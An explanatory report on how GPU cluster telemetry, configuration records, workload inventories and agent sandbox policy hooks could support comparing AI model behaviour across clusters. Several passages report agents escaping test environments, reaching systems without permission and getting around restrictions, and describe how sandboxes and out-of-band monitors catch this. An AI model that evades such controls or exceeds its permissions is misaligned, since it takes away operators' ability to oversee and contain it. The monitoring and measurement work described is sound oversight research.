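# Shared telemetry and policy hooks across GPU clusters as a basis for comparing AI model behaviour

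## What a GPU cluster records and what a comparison of models needs

A GPU cluster consists of many servers that have graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar accelerators and share a fast network. One organisation, the operator, manages them as a single system. The operator may have developed the AI model that runs there, or it may be a cloud company or university running someone else's. The cluster's hardware and software automatically produce measurements and event records, called telemetry, which operators collect mostly to find faults and keep services running.

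The same records might also help people compare how an AI model behaves on different clusters. Clusters would need to report the same kinds of data in the same format through common interfaces, most importantly in the software that chip vendors supply with their accelerators. This is mostly a proposal. Many of the parts exist, but engineers built nearly all of them for other purposes.

In a hypothetical case, two operators download the same open-weight model (one whose trained parameters, or weights, are public) and test it on the same 500 agent tasks. The model works through each task in many steps, running commands and using other tools. It solves 310 tasks (62%) on cluster A and 290 (58%) on cluster B. The gap could be due to the model, the cluster or chance.

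Chance could easily account for a gap of a few points between two models' scores. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), collected 60,000 agent runs on a set of software-repair tasks and found that a single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The cluster could also account for such a gap. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic kept the model, the test program and the tasks fixed, varied the computing resources for each task, and found a 6-point difference in score between the set-ups with the least and most resources.

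The model could still explain the difference, even though both operators downloaded the same files. Operator B may have loaded the weights at lower numerical precision, or wrapped the prompts in a format the developer never used in training. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists both among the faults that skew scores without raising any error.

The evaluation harness, the program that gives the model its tasks, runs its tools and scores its answers, can also affect the results. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on one coding benchmark under a standardised harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Our two operators use the same harness, but this rules it out as a cause of differences between their results only if the versions and settings also match.

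### One test request, layer by layer

Suppose the model solved task 212 on A and failed it on B. What could the operator of B look up?

The available records include metrics, logs and traces, as defined in the *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for telemetry. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as an error rate. A log is a message with a time stamp. A trace follows one request along its whole path and consists of spans, each of which records the name, timing and some attributes of a single operation. An agent's trace can cover the whole run, including every model call and tool use.

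Before task 212 begins, a scheduler assigns machines to the job. Slurm, a widely used scheduler, keeps a record of each job. The manual distributed by Debian lists fields for the job's number, the machines it used, its final state and the energy it consumed. According to SchedMD, the company behind Slurm, the accounting command shows administrators everyone's jobs but by default shows ordinary users only their own. An outside evaluator with an ordinary account therefore starts with access to fewer job records than the operator has.

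The operator can also write a configuration record, which lists the model, software versions, hardware and settings used to run the workload. One collector documented on pkg.go.dev, an index of software packages, records the GPU model, driver and firmware versions, power limit and other settings. These records don't describe what the model did, but if those of A and B differ in only two lines, an investigator can check those lines first for the cause of a difference in behaviour.

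Once the model starts computing, the accelerators produce device counters, which are readings such as power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded these counters every second for 31 days on 756 NVIDIA GPUs of six types in an academic cluster. The recording used less than 0.05% of processor time and produced 20 to 100 megabytes of compressed logs per server per day. They used time stamps and the scheduler's allocations to assign each second of each GPU to a job. Some counters were missing on some GPU types, so even within one cluster the records did not all contain the same readings.

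That assignment worked because each job had its GPUs to itself. A server that answers test requests usually processes several at once on the same GPUs. vLLM's *Metrics*, part of the documentation for a popular open-source serving engine, shows eight requests running at once in its sample output, and a power reading for that second would cover all eight. Even with one request on the chip, a reading of 300 watts does not show whether the model is writing a correct program or deleting the test file.

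The serving engine, the software that loads the model and answers requests, keeps records that are more directly about the answers. vLLM counts the tokens (word fragments) that go in and come out, measures delays, and records why each answer ended: the model stopped by itself, the answer reached the length limit, or something aborted the request. If operator B had set a shorter limit, more of B's answers would reach it, and some of the lost tasks would be unfinished work. vLLM also publishes a small configuration record of its cache settings, in a form meant for comparing running copies of the engine.

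These metrics are totals and distributions over many requests, so they could show that B cut off more answers than A, but not whether it cut off its answer to task 212. vLLM also labels each metric with the model's name, but two clusters that report the same name may have loaded different weights. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* describes servers that drop the end of an over-long prompt without warning, so that the model fails a task it never fully received. Comparing the token counts for the same prompt on A and B could expose this, if somebody kept the counts for each request.

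Traces can supply that detail. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines fields for each call to a model: the model requested, the model that replied, the temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is), the random seed, token counts and the reason the answer ended. The conventions are still in development and require only the operation name and provider name in every case. Recording the temperature is recommended but not required, so two traces can both comply without showing whether A and B used the same temperature.

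A larger gap is the missing text. Software that follows the conventions should not record instructions, prompts or outputs by default, because they are bulky and often sensitive. The operator has to turn on recording, or store the text elsewhere and put a reference in the trace. A default trace of task 212 might therefore hold the timings and token counts of twelve model calls, but none of the text the model wrote.

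When the model calls a tool, the harness runs it, and a further span can record the tool's name and any error. Recording the tool's arguments and results is again optional. At this layer, the cluster alone can determine the outcome. Anthropic describes a statistics task from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents solve at a command line, for which some models begin by installing a large bundle of Python packages. This works when the task's container (the sealed-off environment in which it runs) has ample memory, but when memory is tight, the container crashes during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. The run scores zero, but the tool record would have pointed to the memory limit. A later version, Terminal-Bench 4.0, recalibrates time, processor and memory limits using Anthropic's method.

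A policy hook is a point in the software or hardware path where a rule can inspect an action, allow or refuse it, and log the decision. The hook may act before the tool runs. Suppose that in task 212 the model tries to download a file from the internet on both clusters. Only cluster B has a rule against this, so cluster A allows the download and cluster B refuses it. A log of policy decisions would explain the difference and, unlike a power reading, would record what the model attempted. The log would also depend heavily on the rules, because a cluster without the rule has no refusals to count.

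Finally, the harness checks the result and writes a score. OpenTelemetry also has fields for the name of the evaluation, a numerical value and a label such as "pass" or "fail".

| Layer | Example field | Who controls the record | What it says about behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Job number, machines used | Operator | Nothing directly; ties other records to a job |
| Driver and firmware | Driver version | Operator, through vendor software | Nothing directly; lists possible causes |
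| Device counters | Power in watts | Operator, through vendor software | Almost nothing; can expose faults or throttling |
| Serving engine | Reason the answer ended | Operator | A little, such as a rise in cut-off answers |
| Model call | Temperature, output tokens | Whoever runs the harness or application | An outline by default; much more with the text |
| Tool call | Tool name, error type | Whoever runs the harness or application | Which tools the model used, and how they failed |
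| Policy decision | Allowed or refused (illustrative) | Whoever writes the rules | What the model attempted, where a rule applied |
| Score | Pass or fail | Evaluator | Whether the task succeeded, without the reason |

The records most informative about behaviour are near the bottom of the table, and they are also the most likely to contain private text. The chip vendor's software is strongest for the records near the top.

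Somebody has to join these rows to explain task 212. NVIDIA's *Telemetry and Observability* describes a design that links records by timestamp, machine identifier and trace identifier. The design keeps detailed data in fast storage for one or two weeks and data for long-term analysis in an archive for months or years. The pipeline can also filter and sample records. If an evaluator asks about B's result a month later, the records available depend on what the operator had already chosen to keep.

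### Comparing machines and comparing models

Operators routinely compare hardware on speed, energy and faults, and telemetry serves this purpose well. NVIDIA's guide to monitoring its systems gives the example of a training job that lost six hours of throughput to a single degraded network link while the usual GPU readings stayed normal. The guide is meant to help operators find such a component before it wastes more GPU hours. Lei and colleagues studied energy use and found that, while programs were loaded, GPUs spent 19.7% of the time drawing high power but doing almost nothing.

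A comparison of model behaviour needs different data, including how often the model gets the task right, how often it refuses, which tools it chooses, and whether it takes actions outside the task. The pass rate measures only the first of these. In *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026), agents got around an experimental restriction while pursuing their assigned tasks, apparently without trying to raise their scores. Two runs could have the same 62% pass rate even if agents got around a restriction in only one of them.

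Both kinds of comparison depend on how the system serves the workload. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) writes a measured outcome as Y = Φ(W, S), where W is the workload and S is the way the system serves it. The same application can look limited by the model when the model is slow, and limited by its tools when the environment that runs them is slow. A study that describes S poorly may therefore attribute a hardware bottleneck to the workload. The paper is about system performance, but the same problem applies to pass rates. Nobody can attribute the 4-point difference between A and B to the model without knowing S on both clusters. In a comparison of models, device counters and configuration records therefore serve chiefly as evidence about S. They help rule out causes, but evidence of the behaviour itself has to come from traces, policy logs and scores.

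### Repeatability, reproducibility and comparability

Reruns would resolve this, and measurement science has a term for the conditions they need. JCGM's *2.20 repeatability condition of measurement*, an entry in the international vocabulary kept by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, specifies the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with repeated measurements over a short time. Repeatability is how closely results agree under those conditions. To measure it here, we would run the 500 tasks on cluster A repeatedly with nothing changed.

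Operating conditions are hard to reproduce. Anthropic's engineers noticed, though they did not formally measure it, that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because traffic slowed the model's responses. A rerun on the same cluster at a busier hour may therefore not take place under the same conditions.

Reproducibility concerns agreement when conditions change. JCGM's *2.25 measurement reproducibility* defines it as precision under reproducibility conditions, which JCGM describes as different locations, operators and measuring systems. Cluster B's run tests reproducibility. JCGM adds that a specification should state, as far as practical, which conditions changed and which did not, and a pair of good configuration records would provide much of that list. Repeated runs on A should come first, because if they already range from 58% to 64%, B's 58% needs no special explanation.

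Computer scientists sometimes use these words differently. The computing society ACM once took its terms from the same vocabulary, but its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* swapped "reproducibility" and "replication", so a result now counts as reproduced when a different team obtains it with the same set-up. The measurement-science sense is the useful one here, because the set-up varies between clusters.

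Two results are comparable when the difference between them reflects the thing measured and not how the operators measured it. The scores of 62% and 58% aren't comparable yet. The two operators would first need repeated runs, matching descriptions of their set-ups, and records of the model's behaviour that mean the same thing on both clusters.

There are three proposals for how to supply this. The first is to rely on the chip vendor's platform, whose software already reads the devices and their configuration. The second is to write vendor-neutral standards, so that clusters built from different makers' chips report fields with the same meaning. The third is to have a public measurement body define and check the measurements, so that vendors and operators do not assess themselves. Others think evaluators would learn more from deeper access to models and better tests than from any shared telemetry.

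## The case for the chip vendor's own telemetry and configuration records

Two operators can compare their clusters' records only if both kept the same kinds of data. Getting organisations to do that usually takes an agreed standard or a legal duty. A chip vendor might need neither, because operators already depend on its software to run the chips. If NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI accelerators, added a telemetry field to its software, many clusters could start reporting it after their next update.

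NVIDIA presents its tools as ways to keep GPUs healthy and busy, so somebody would have to build the parts needed to compare models, but the hardware is already being produced on a large scale. MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC* reports that the company was making more than 1,000 racks of its Vera Rubin systems a month, and that Amazon and Google Cloud were among those using them in production. At 72 GPUs to a rack, that is over 72,000 GPUs a month. This rate suggests how fast a new default could spread, though it doesn't show how many clusters run the monitoring software. NVIDIA also publishes standards and expectations for its partner clouds that cover telemetry and fleet management, so it already has a way to ask them to keep particular records.

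Operators have a reason to install the vendor's monitoring tools, since early warning of a failing GPU saves them money. An evaluator's separate monitoring program would offer them less. The vendor also writes both the driver and the tools that read it, so power readings from two clusters can come from the same code. If the clusters used chips from different makers, an evaluator would first have to check that the power field means the same thing on both.

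### Reading the devices

NVIDIA Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) runs on each server and reads the device counters. In its guide to monitoring tools, NVIDIA assigns DCGM to GPU health and performance, a category that includes hardware error codes and traffic over NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs.

Suppose the cooling failed in one of cluster B's racks. The GPUs would slow down to avoid overheating, the model would answer more slowly, and some of the 20 tasks that B lost might have run out of time. DCGM's readings would point to the fault, but they stay on the server unless somebody collects them. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that DCGM has no central display and typically needs custom integration. Two operators who both use it may still collect different readings at different intervals and store them in different databases.

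Fleet Intelligence, generally available since May 2026, adds the central display. The operator installs a small monitoring program on every GPU server. (NVIDIA calls this program an agent, but it is unrelated to the AI agents that work on test tasks.) According to NVIDIA (2026), the program takes readings from DCGM and from GPUd, another open-source monitor, and streams them to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. The operator sees the whole fleet on one dashboard and can receive alerts about faults.

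According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the service also records part of each machine's configuration, namely the versions of the GPU driver, operating system, kernel and CUDA (NVIDIA's software layer for running programs on GPUs). The operator can download this inventory as a spreadsheet, and the service keeps data for 365 days by default. An evaluator who asked about B's result a month later could therefore still find out which driver B had used, if the operator was willing to share it.

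NVIDIA recommends checking that drivers, firmware and BIOS settings (the server's start-up configuration) are consistent, partly "to ensure reproducible results". Comparing models requires something close to this, but the check covers only one operator's fleet. If every server on A had one driver and every server on B had another, both fleets would pass, and the operators would have to exchange inventories to see the difference. NVIDIA's *Release notes* describe a public interface to all Fleet Intelligence data, which would make this easier because an evaluator with permission could query it with a script. The monitoring program now also reports how often it takes readings, which matters when comparing two clusters because a reading every minute can miss a ten-second slowdown that a reading every second would catch.

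The service does not cover the model. NVIDIA states that the program collects only machine telemetry and state data, and the user guide describes no fields for prompts, answers or model weights. Cluster B could therefore serve the model at half the numerical precision of cluster A and still produce a matching report. The service also supports only three generations of NVIDIA hardware (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin), and only Blackwell and Vera Rubin can supply attestation, a signed statement by the device about its firmware. A university that runs its tests on A100 GPUs, which predate Hopper, could not use the service.

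### Recipes and certification

Fleet Intelligence records a cluster's existing set-up, while NVIDIA's AI Cluster Runtime (AICR) specifies the set-up before anyone installs it. AICR is for clusters that use Kubernetes, an open-source system for starting and managing containers across many servers. NVIDIA (2026) explains that small differences in drivers, kernels and other components can cause hard-to-diagnose failures, so AICR publishes combinations known to work.

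Each combination is a "recipe" for one pairing of hardware and purpose on one cloud and operating system. It specifies the components, their exact versions and settings, the order of installation and the checks that the cluster should pass. AICR turns the recipe into a bundle of installation files, and the same inputs always produce the same files. The bundle includes checksums, which are short strings computed from the files' contents. Two operators could compare these to confirm that they started from identical copies.

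If A and B both used the same recipe, they would rule out many possible causes before running any tasks. Sometimes they need different recipes, for example if A is in Google's cloud and B is in its operator's own building. Comparing the two recipes line by line would still give them a first draft of JCGM's list of changed and unchanged conditions, which is much easier to draw up in advance than to reconstruct after an odd result.

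A recipe records only the planned configuration, so it will not show any setting an engineer later changes by hand. It also does not cover the model, because the teams that run models define and update their workloads independently of it. If B's team had set a shorter limit on the length of answers, the evaluator would have to look for that limit elsewhere.

AICR is part of DSX OS, a larger set of open-source tools that also tests whether the finished cluster works. Basic health checks can miss a weak GPU, just as the usual readings missed the degraded network link in NVIDIA's monitoring guide. The Cluster Readiness Engine that NVIDIA (2026) describes therefore tests communication between GPUs, runs training jobs and compares the performance with set thresholds. When a group of machines fails, the engine splits it and tests the parts until it narrows the fault down to the suspect machines.

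Certification goes out of date as operators replace servers and update drivers. Another DSX OS component, NVSentinel, watches for faults and can take an unhealthy machine out of service, and the machine can then stay out until it passes the tests again. A driver upgrade can also trigger recertification. An evaluator could require both clusters to pass shortly before and after the 500 tasks, which would make a hidden hardware fault a much less likely explanation for the 4-point gap.

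However, the tests NVIDIA describes measure performance and readiness, not whether a model gives the right answers. A cluster that wraps every prompt in the wrong format could pass all of them. It might be possible to extend the engine to run a reference workload (a fixed model with fixed inputs and settings) and compare the outputs between clusters. Much of the machinery for running tests on demand and storing the results already exists. The harder part would be deciding how far two clusters' answers may differ before one fails the test.

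### An inventory of the AI workloads

None of these tools lists the models on a cluster. To fill that gap, NVIDIA borrowed the software bill of materials from software security. This is a formal list of a program's components and their origins. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used library, a company can use the list to see which of its programs contain it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) describes how people extended the idea first to hardware and then to AI systems. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first guidance on what such a list should contain for AI, beyond the usual software entries. The guidance's stated goal is to secure AI systems and their supply chains, so comparing models is again a secondary use.

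The tool NVIDIA chose, k8s-aibom, comes from Google. *Securing the AI supply chain on GKE* (Messenger, 2026) introduced it as a way to find "shadow AI", meaning AI programs that staff run without registering them. The tool watches the list of workloads that Kubernetes keeps. It searches each workload's environment variables, start command and container image name (the image is the package that holds a program and what it needs to run) for signs of known AI software. It can recognise serving engines such as vLLM, agent frameworks and evaluation harnesses. It then writes a bill of materials in CycloneDX 1.6, a public format that other security tools can read.

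The tool also marks how it arrived at each entry. If the start command names the model, the entry is "declared". If the tool worked out the entry from a pattern, such as an image name that begins with "vllm", it is "inferred". If some AI software is clearly present but the tool can't establish the model or version, the entry is "unresolved". These categories help an evaluator treat guesses differently from explicit settings. But even a declared entry records only what somebody typed, so, like vLLM's labels, it does not confirm which weights the cluster loaded.

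In November 2026 NVIDIA made k8s-aibom a component of AICR. According to NVIDIA's *Validating GPU Platforms with Runtime AI Inventory* (2026), two recipes enable it by default, both for running models on H100 GPUs in Google's managed Kubernetes service. It is optional in other recipes for that service. The inventory lists the model and the serving engine, which Fleet Intelligence does not. The tool writes an identical document whenever the cluster's state is identical, so an evaluator can compare the files from before and after a test and treat any changed line as a real change in the tool's inputs.

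The tool also seems to use few computing resources. NVIDIA cites a test in which it made about four requests a minute to Kubernetes, used 2.2 thousandths of a processor core on average and held 28 to 34 mebibytes of memory. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Adds AI Workload Inventories to Two H100 Kubernetes Recipes* (2026) reports that the k8s-aibom project measured these figures over 15 minutes of steady operation on servers without GPUs, while the GPU workloads were still waiting to start. The result is good evidence that the tool adds little load to a quiet cluster, but it doesn't cover a busy evaluation that starts a new container for each of 500 tasks. Nobody measured the effect on a model's speed either, although a program that runs apart from the model has no obvious way to slow it much.

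The coverage has more serious limits. The inventory includes only supported kinds of workload that carry a recognised sign of AI software. If a company wrote its own serving engine and gave it an unfamiliar name, the inventory might omit it. The tool monitors only Kubernetes, so it would also miss a job that Slurm starts directly on a server. Administrators also choose which parts of the cluster produce records. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the inventory lists everything the cluster ran.

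An entry also does not prove that the model ran. EconoTimes points out that the tool can write one before the workload starts. If B's operator requested eight GPUs and none ever became free, the inventory could still list the model. To find out whether the model answered any requests, the evaluator would have to check traces or the serving engine's counters.

Messenger makes the bolder claim that auditors get an unalterable record of what the cluster executed, because the tool can export its records to a Google storage service under a rule that prevents anyone from overwriting them. The rule is useful because it stops an operator from quietly editing the record after a disappointing score. But it only protects what the tool wrote. If the tool recorded a plan, the evaluator gets a tamper-resistant copy of that plan rather than a record of what the cluster executed.

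### Two servers running different code under one tag

NVIDIA's main example of why clusters need an inventory is how container images are named. Operators often refer to an image by a name and a tag, such as "engine:latest", but the publisher can move the tag to a newer image at any time, so two servers with the same tag on record can run different code. A digest is a string computed from the image's contents, so it changes whenever they do.

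On cluster B, for example, server 1 might download "engine:latest" on Monday. On Wednesday, the engine's developers publish a new build that formats tool calls slightly differently, and they move the tag to it. On Thursday, the operator adds server 2, which downloads "engine:latest" and gets the new build. The deployment file still lists a single image. On Friday, the operator runs the 500 tasks, half on each server.

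The model solves 155 of 250 tasks (62%) on server 1, the same rate as on cluster A, and 135 of 250 (54%) on server 2. The total is 290 of 500, which matches B's score of 58%. Both servers are healthy and have the same driver, so neither DCGM nor Fleet Intelligence would reveal a problem. The operator would probably report in good faith that both clusters ran the same model on the same engine.

An evaluator who had the digest from each server, and a trace showing which server handled each task, could score each build separately and see the pattern. That would be a strong clue, but not proof. With 250 independent tasks on each build, two equally good builds would differ by 8 points or more about 7% of the time by chance. The evaluator should therefore run the same tasks on both builds before blaming the new one.

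The inventory may not always supply those digests. It draws on the workload's specification and any status information Kubernetes has about the running containers. If the specification contains only "engine:latest", an entry the tool writes before any server has fetched the image can hold only the tag. A later entry could include the digest. The tool also combines related workloads into one record for the workload that owns them, so the evaluator may have to do extra work to match digests with servers.

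Operators could avoid the problem by specifying images by digest from the start. NVIDIA does this for the k8s-aibom controller that AICR installs, and NVIDIA's *Supply chain verification* ties signed build records to digests. AICR can also list its own components in CycloneDX, and the documentation on pkg.go.dev shows that it separates the tag from the digest when it reads an image's name. But the practice has been hard to apply everywhere. In a planning note from May 2026 or earlier, NVIDIA excluded about 14 images in one component and about eight in another from this work, because most of the installation packages provide no field for a digest. NVIDIA planned instead to check digests as images entered the cluster, and may have since done so.

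EconoTimes reports that the two tools do not yet compare the planned set-up in the recipe with the entries collected in the inventory, and that NVIDIA described this comparison as a later step. For now, an evaluator must compare the two by hand to check whether B ran what its operator had planned.

### Joining the records

Three different programs hold the digest, server and task result that the example needed. Minerva, which NVIDIA announced on 22 October 2026, connects some records of this sort automatically. *NVIDIA launches Minerva to monitor sprawling AI factory GPU fleets* (Rojas, 2026) describes how it combines signals from GPUs, networks, storage, schedulers and AI workloads. It uses these to map the cluster's parts, down to switches and cables, and the jobs that run on them. An operator can then trace a slow job to the component responsible.

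The map could save evaluators a lot of work when they compare models. If task 212 failed because a storage drive was slowing down, the evaluator could trace the job to its servers and then to the drive, without matching time stamps across several databases. But Minerva is meant to raise what NVIDIA calls yield, which includes GPU hours, uptime and the number of tokens produced, and none of these measures whether a model's answers are correct.

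Another difficulty is that Minerva detects faults by learning what normal operation looks like and flagging departures from it. That suits an operator who wants to know what changed since last week, but an evaluator needs to know how A differs from B. If all of B's GPUs had run under a low power limit since installation, the limit would count as normal operation there and might never trigger an alert.

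There is also little experience with Minerva so far. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Adds Workload Monitoring to Its Minerva AI Factory Platform* (2026) found Minerva 1.0.0 listed as beta software, available to selected customers and with no date for general release. The cloud company IREN was already using it, and IBM and Tesla were among those that planned to. IREN's chief technology officer praised it for helping staff with maintenance, which is a fair test of its intended use but little evidence of how well it would work for comparing AI models' behaviour.

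### Participation and control of the data

These tools are optional, which matters a lot for a comparison across many clusters but hardly at all for A and B, whose operators have agreed to cooperate. An operator that had cut numerical precision to save money, and suspected that answers had got worse, would have a good reason to stay out. Jacobs makes a similar point about Fleet Intelligence, which shows where GPUs are. It might discourage chip smugglers, but an operator with something to hide can decline to take part. A comparison based only on volunteers could make clusters in general look more alike than they are.

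Participants in Fleet Intelligence send their data to NVIDIA. Several months of power and utilisation data could reveal when a developer was training a large model, which the developer may prefer to keep private. NVIDIA also has a stake in the results, because it sells the hardware and develops Nemotron, a family of models that competes with some of those an evaluator might test. If a defective GPU caused B's low score, the company that made the GPU would hold the evidence.

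NVIDIA answered several of these worries in December 2025, before it released the service. It said that customers choose whether to install the software and manage the data themselves, and that the software is read-only and cannot change how a GPU operates. It also said that its GPUs have no kill switches, backdoors or hardware tracking technology. Operators can inspect the monitoring program's open-source code and save a sample of its output to their own disk to see what it collects.

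These are good answers to the fear that NVIDIA could interfere with a customer's cluster, but they address the use of the data less fully. Anyone can check what the program sends, but its source code does not show what the cloud service does with the data. NVIDIA also said in its launch post that the service will continuously gather anonymous signals about faults from all its users to predict failures. That may well benefit customers, but it means they do not have sole control of everything the program collects.

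An operator can avoid some of this dependence. NVIDIA's (2026) documentation for the monitoring program lists a local interface that provides the readings in common formats. An operator could use it to pass selected readings directly to an evaluator. NVIDIA would still control the software, including which fields exist, which generations of hardware it supports and when a definition changes. Operators currently pay nothing for the service, and an evaluator who built a long series of measurements on it would depend on NVIDIA keeping the fields the same.

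### Other makers' chips

The gap is largest when cluster B has no NVIDIA chips. Other makers have their own monitoring tools, such as AMD SMI, Google's tpu-info for its TPU chips, and Amazon's Neuron Monitor for its Trainium and Inferentia chips. ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*, a Russian news report, adds that AMD, Intel and cloud operators are building competing telemetry and diagnostic platforms. Each vendor has the same advantage on its own hardware that NVIDIA has on NVIDIA hardware. If A ran on NVIDIA GPUs and B on Google's TPUs, Fleet Intelligence could describe only A's accelerators.

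Some of NVIDIA's software also works with other makers' hardware. MarketBeat reports a partnership with the chip maker Cerebras in which NVIDIA's GPUs would process the prompt and Cerebras machines would handle other parts of producing the answer. Dynamo, NVIDIA's open-source serving software, would coordinate the two. Dynamo's records might then cover a request's path across both makers' chips, although DCGM would take readings only from the NVIDIA GPUs.

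Of the tools NVIDIA offers, k8s-aibom, which Google wrote, is probably the easiest to use outside NVIDIA systems. According to Messenger, it runs on any standard Kubernetes cluster, and since it reads workload descriptions rather than data from the chips, it should work similarly with AMD GPUs or TPUs. Its records use a public format.

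## Policy hooks in agent runtimes and what their logs could measure

NVIDIA's monitoring tools could show which driver and serving engine cluster B used, but not what the agent tried to do there. A policy hook can record some of that, because it checks the agent's actions as they happen. NVIDIA launched a set of hooks for AI agents, the Open Agent Safety Platform, on 28 September 2026, after several developers reported that agents had left their test environments and reached systems they had no permission to use. The platform is a security product, and comparing models would be a new use for its logs.

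The platform has two parts. OpenShell is open-source software that runs an agent inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access to files and networks. Sentry is an optional hardware design that monitors the agent from a separate processor. In October NVIDIA extended the platform into the OpenShell Reference Architecture. According to IT-Online's *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (2026), this adds Vera Rubin systems to run the models and Vera processors to run the agents' harnesses.

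### How a hook handles one request

Suppose cluster B ran task 212, the one with the refused download, in an OpenShell sandbox. An agent there can't reach the internet directly. Its requests go to a supervisor, a program that NVIDIA places outside the agent's workload so that the model's output can't influence it. The supervisor checks each request against written rules, forwards or refuses it, and logs the decision.

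The operator writes the rules in a text file. In NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, each network rule names some destinations and the programs that may connect to them, and OpenShell blocks any connection the rules don't allow. A rule can also limit what the agent does at a destination. The "read-only" preset lets it fetch data, "read-write" also lets it create or change data, and "full" permits everything. An agent with read-only access to GitHub could read a bug report but not post a reply. File rules stay fixed for the life of the sandbox, but the operator can change network rules while the agent is working.

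NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging* describes the resulting records. The entry for a refused download lists the program that made the request, the destination, the decision and a reason such as "no matching policy". OpenShell sorts these entries into the event classes of the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), a public standard for security records.

Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a chip that handles a server's network traffic. In the design that NVIDIA (2026) published at launch, this chip sits on the only path between the agent's server and the model. Sentry can therefore inspect what the agent and the model send each other, without relying on the agent to report it. It also examines the memory of the agent's environment. Specialised AI models can flag "drift", behaviour that departs from what the operator intended, and Sentry can attach attestation to its records. This is out-of-band monitoring,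 because the monitor runs on a separate machine from the software it monitors.

NVIDIA states that Sentry can isolate an agent within milliseconds of the agent trying to cross its boundary. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, a German news report, leaves open how reliably Sentry would recognise unwanted behaviour and says this depends partly on how well the operator sets the rules.

### From decisions to rates

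A common hook would let an evaluator send the same rules to every cluster along with the tasks. OpenShell computes a checksum, or hash, from the rules in force, which NVIDIA offers as a way to verify them. If clusters A and B report the same hash, they have loaded the same rules. The clusters don't need matching accelerators, because the agent runs on ordinary processors. Cluster B could serve the model from Google's TPUs and still run the agent in OpenShell.

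The evaluator could then count events such as refused requests, requests for more permission, and tool calls outside the scope of the task. OpenShell doesn't publish these counts, but its logged connections include the sandbox's identifier, so a harness that gave every task its own sandbox could match each refusal to a task. To count out-of-scope tool calls, the evaluator would have to decide in advance which tools each task needs.

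Here are some invented results for the 500 tasks, before anyone has checked that the rules match:

| Event | Count on A | Per 100 tasks on A | Count on B | Per 100 tasks on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused requests | 60 | 12 | 150 | 30 |
| Requests for more permission | 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool calls outside the task's scope | 10 | 2 | 12 | 2.4 |

The last row shows almost no difference. If the events are independent, ten in 500 tasks is consistent with any underlying rate from about 1 to 3.7 per 100, so the evaluator would need many more tasks to detect a small change in something this rare. In the first row, by contrast, equal underlying rates would almost never produce 150 refusals on one cluster and 60 on the other.

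B's higher refusal rate could reflect stricter rules rather than worse behaviour by the model. Suppose A's rules gave the agent read-write access to GitHub and B's gave it read-only access. The evaluator finds in B's log that 85 of the 150 refusals were attempts to post data to GitHub, which A would have allowed. The other 65 come to 13 per 100 tasks, close to A's 12, so most of the gap came from the rules.

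A shared rule set fixes this problem, provided that the clusters also apply the rules in the same way. Each inspected destination can be set to "enforce", which blocks a forbidden request, or "audit", which logs it and lets it through. If a machine can't apply one of the file rules, OpenShell by default gives a warning and continues. An evaluator could choose the stricter option, which stops the sandbox from starting. The start-up records show how many file rules the sandbox applied and skipped, which the two operators could compare.

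Sometimes the rules can't be identical, for example because cluster B has to fetch software packages from its own internal server. OpenShell includes a "policy prover", which uses formal logic to check whether the permissions in a set of rules stay within a boundary. If they don't, it gives an example of an action that the rules allow but the boundary forbids. The evaluator could set one boundary and ask each operator to keep its rules within it. This would rule out unexpectedly loose rules, but one operator's rules could still be much stricter than the other's.

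The rules must also stay the same for the whole run. Salesforce has connected OpenShell to Slack so staff can approve or reject an agent's requests for more permission. If A's staff approve ten requests on the first morning, the agent may face looser rules on task 400 than on task 1. The log would reveal the change, because it records a new hash when the policy reloads, but it would be simpler to have both operators approve nothing until the run ends.

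### When the hook changes the behaviour

When OpenShell blocks a request, it sends the agent an error that can identify the rule responsible. If the operator has turned on the policy advisor feature, some of these errors also include an instruction to propose the narrowest rule that would help, wait for the new rule to take effect, and try again.

That could explain the second row of the table. If A had the policy advisor on and B had it off, the model asked for permission 15 times on A because the software gave it instructions for asking. The difference of 3 per 100 tasks would then reflect the advisor's setting. The rules file might have the same hash on both clusters even if that setting differed, so the configuration record should include the setting as well.

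One refusal can also lead to several more. An agent that can't reach a download site may try five others and be refused each time, so one problem produces six refusals. The evaluator should therefore also report how many tasks had at least one refusal. If A's 60 refusals came from 40 tasks and B's remaining 65 came from 41, about 8% of tasks on both clusters had a refusal.

A hook may affect more than retries. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon*, NVIDIA warns that agents can stray from their tasks when they meet a blocked action or a missing tool. If so, a hook could cause some of the out-of-scope calls that the evaluator wants to count. Sharing the rules makes the comparison fairer because the model meets the same kinds of refusal on A and B, but it doesn't show how the model would behave without the hook.

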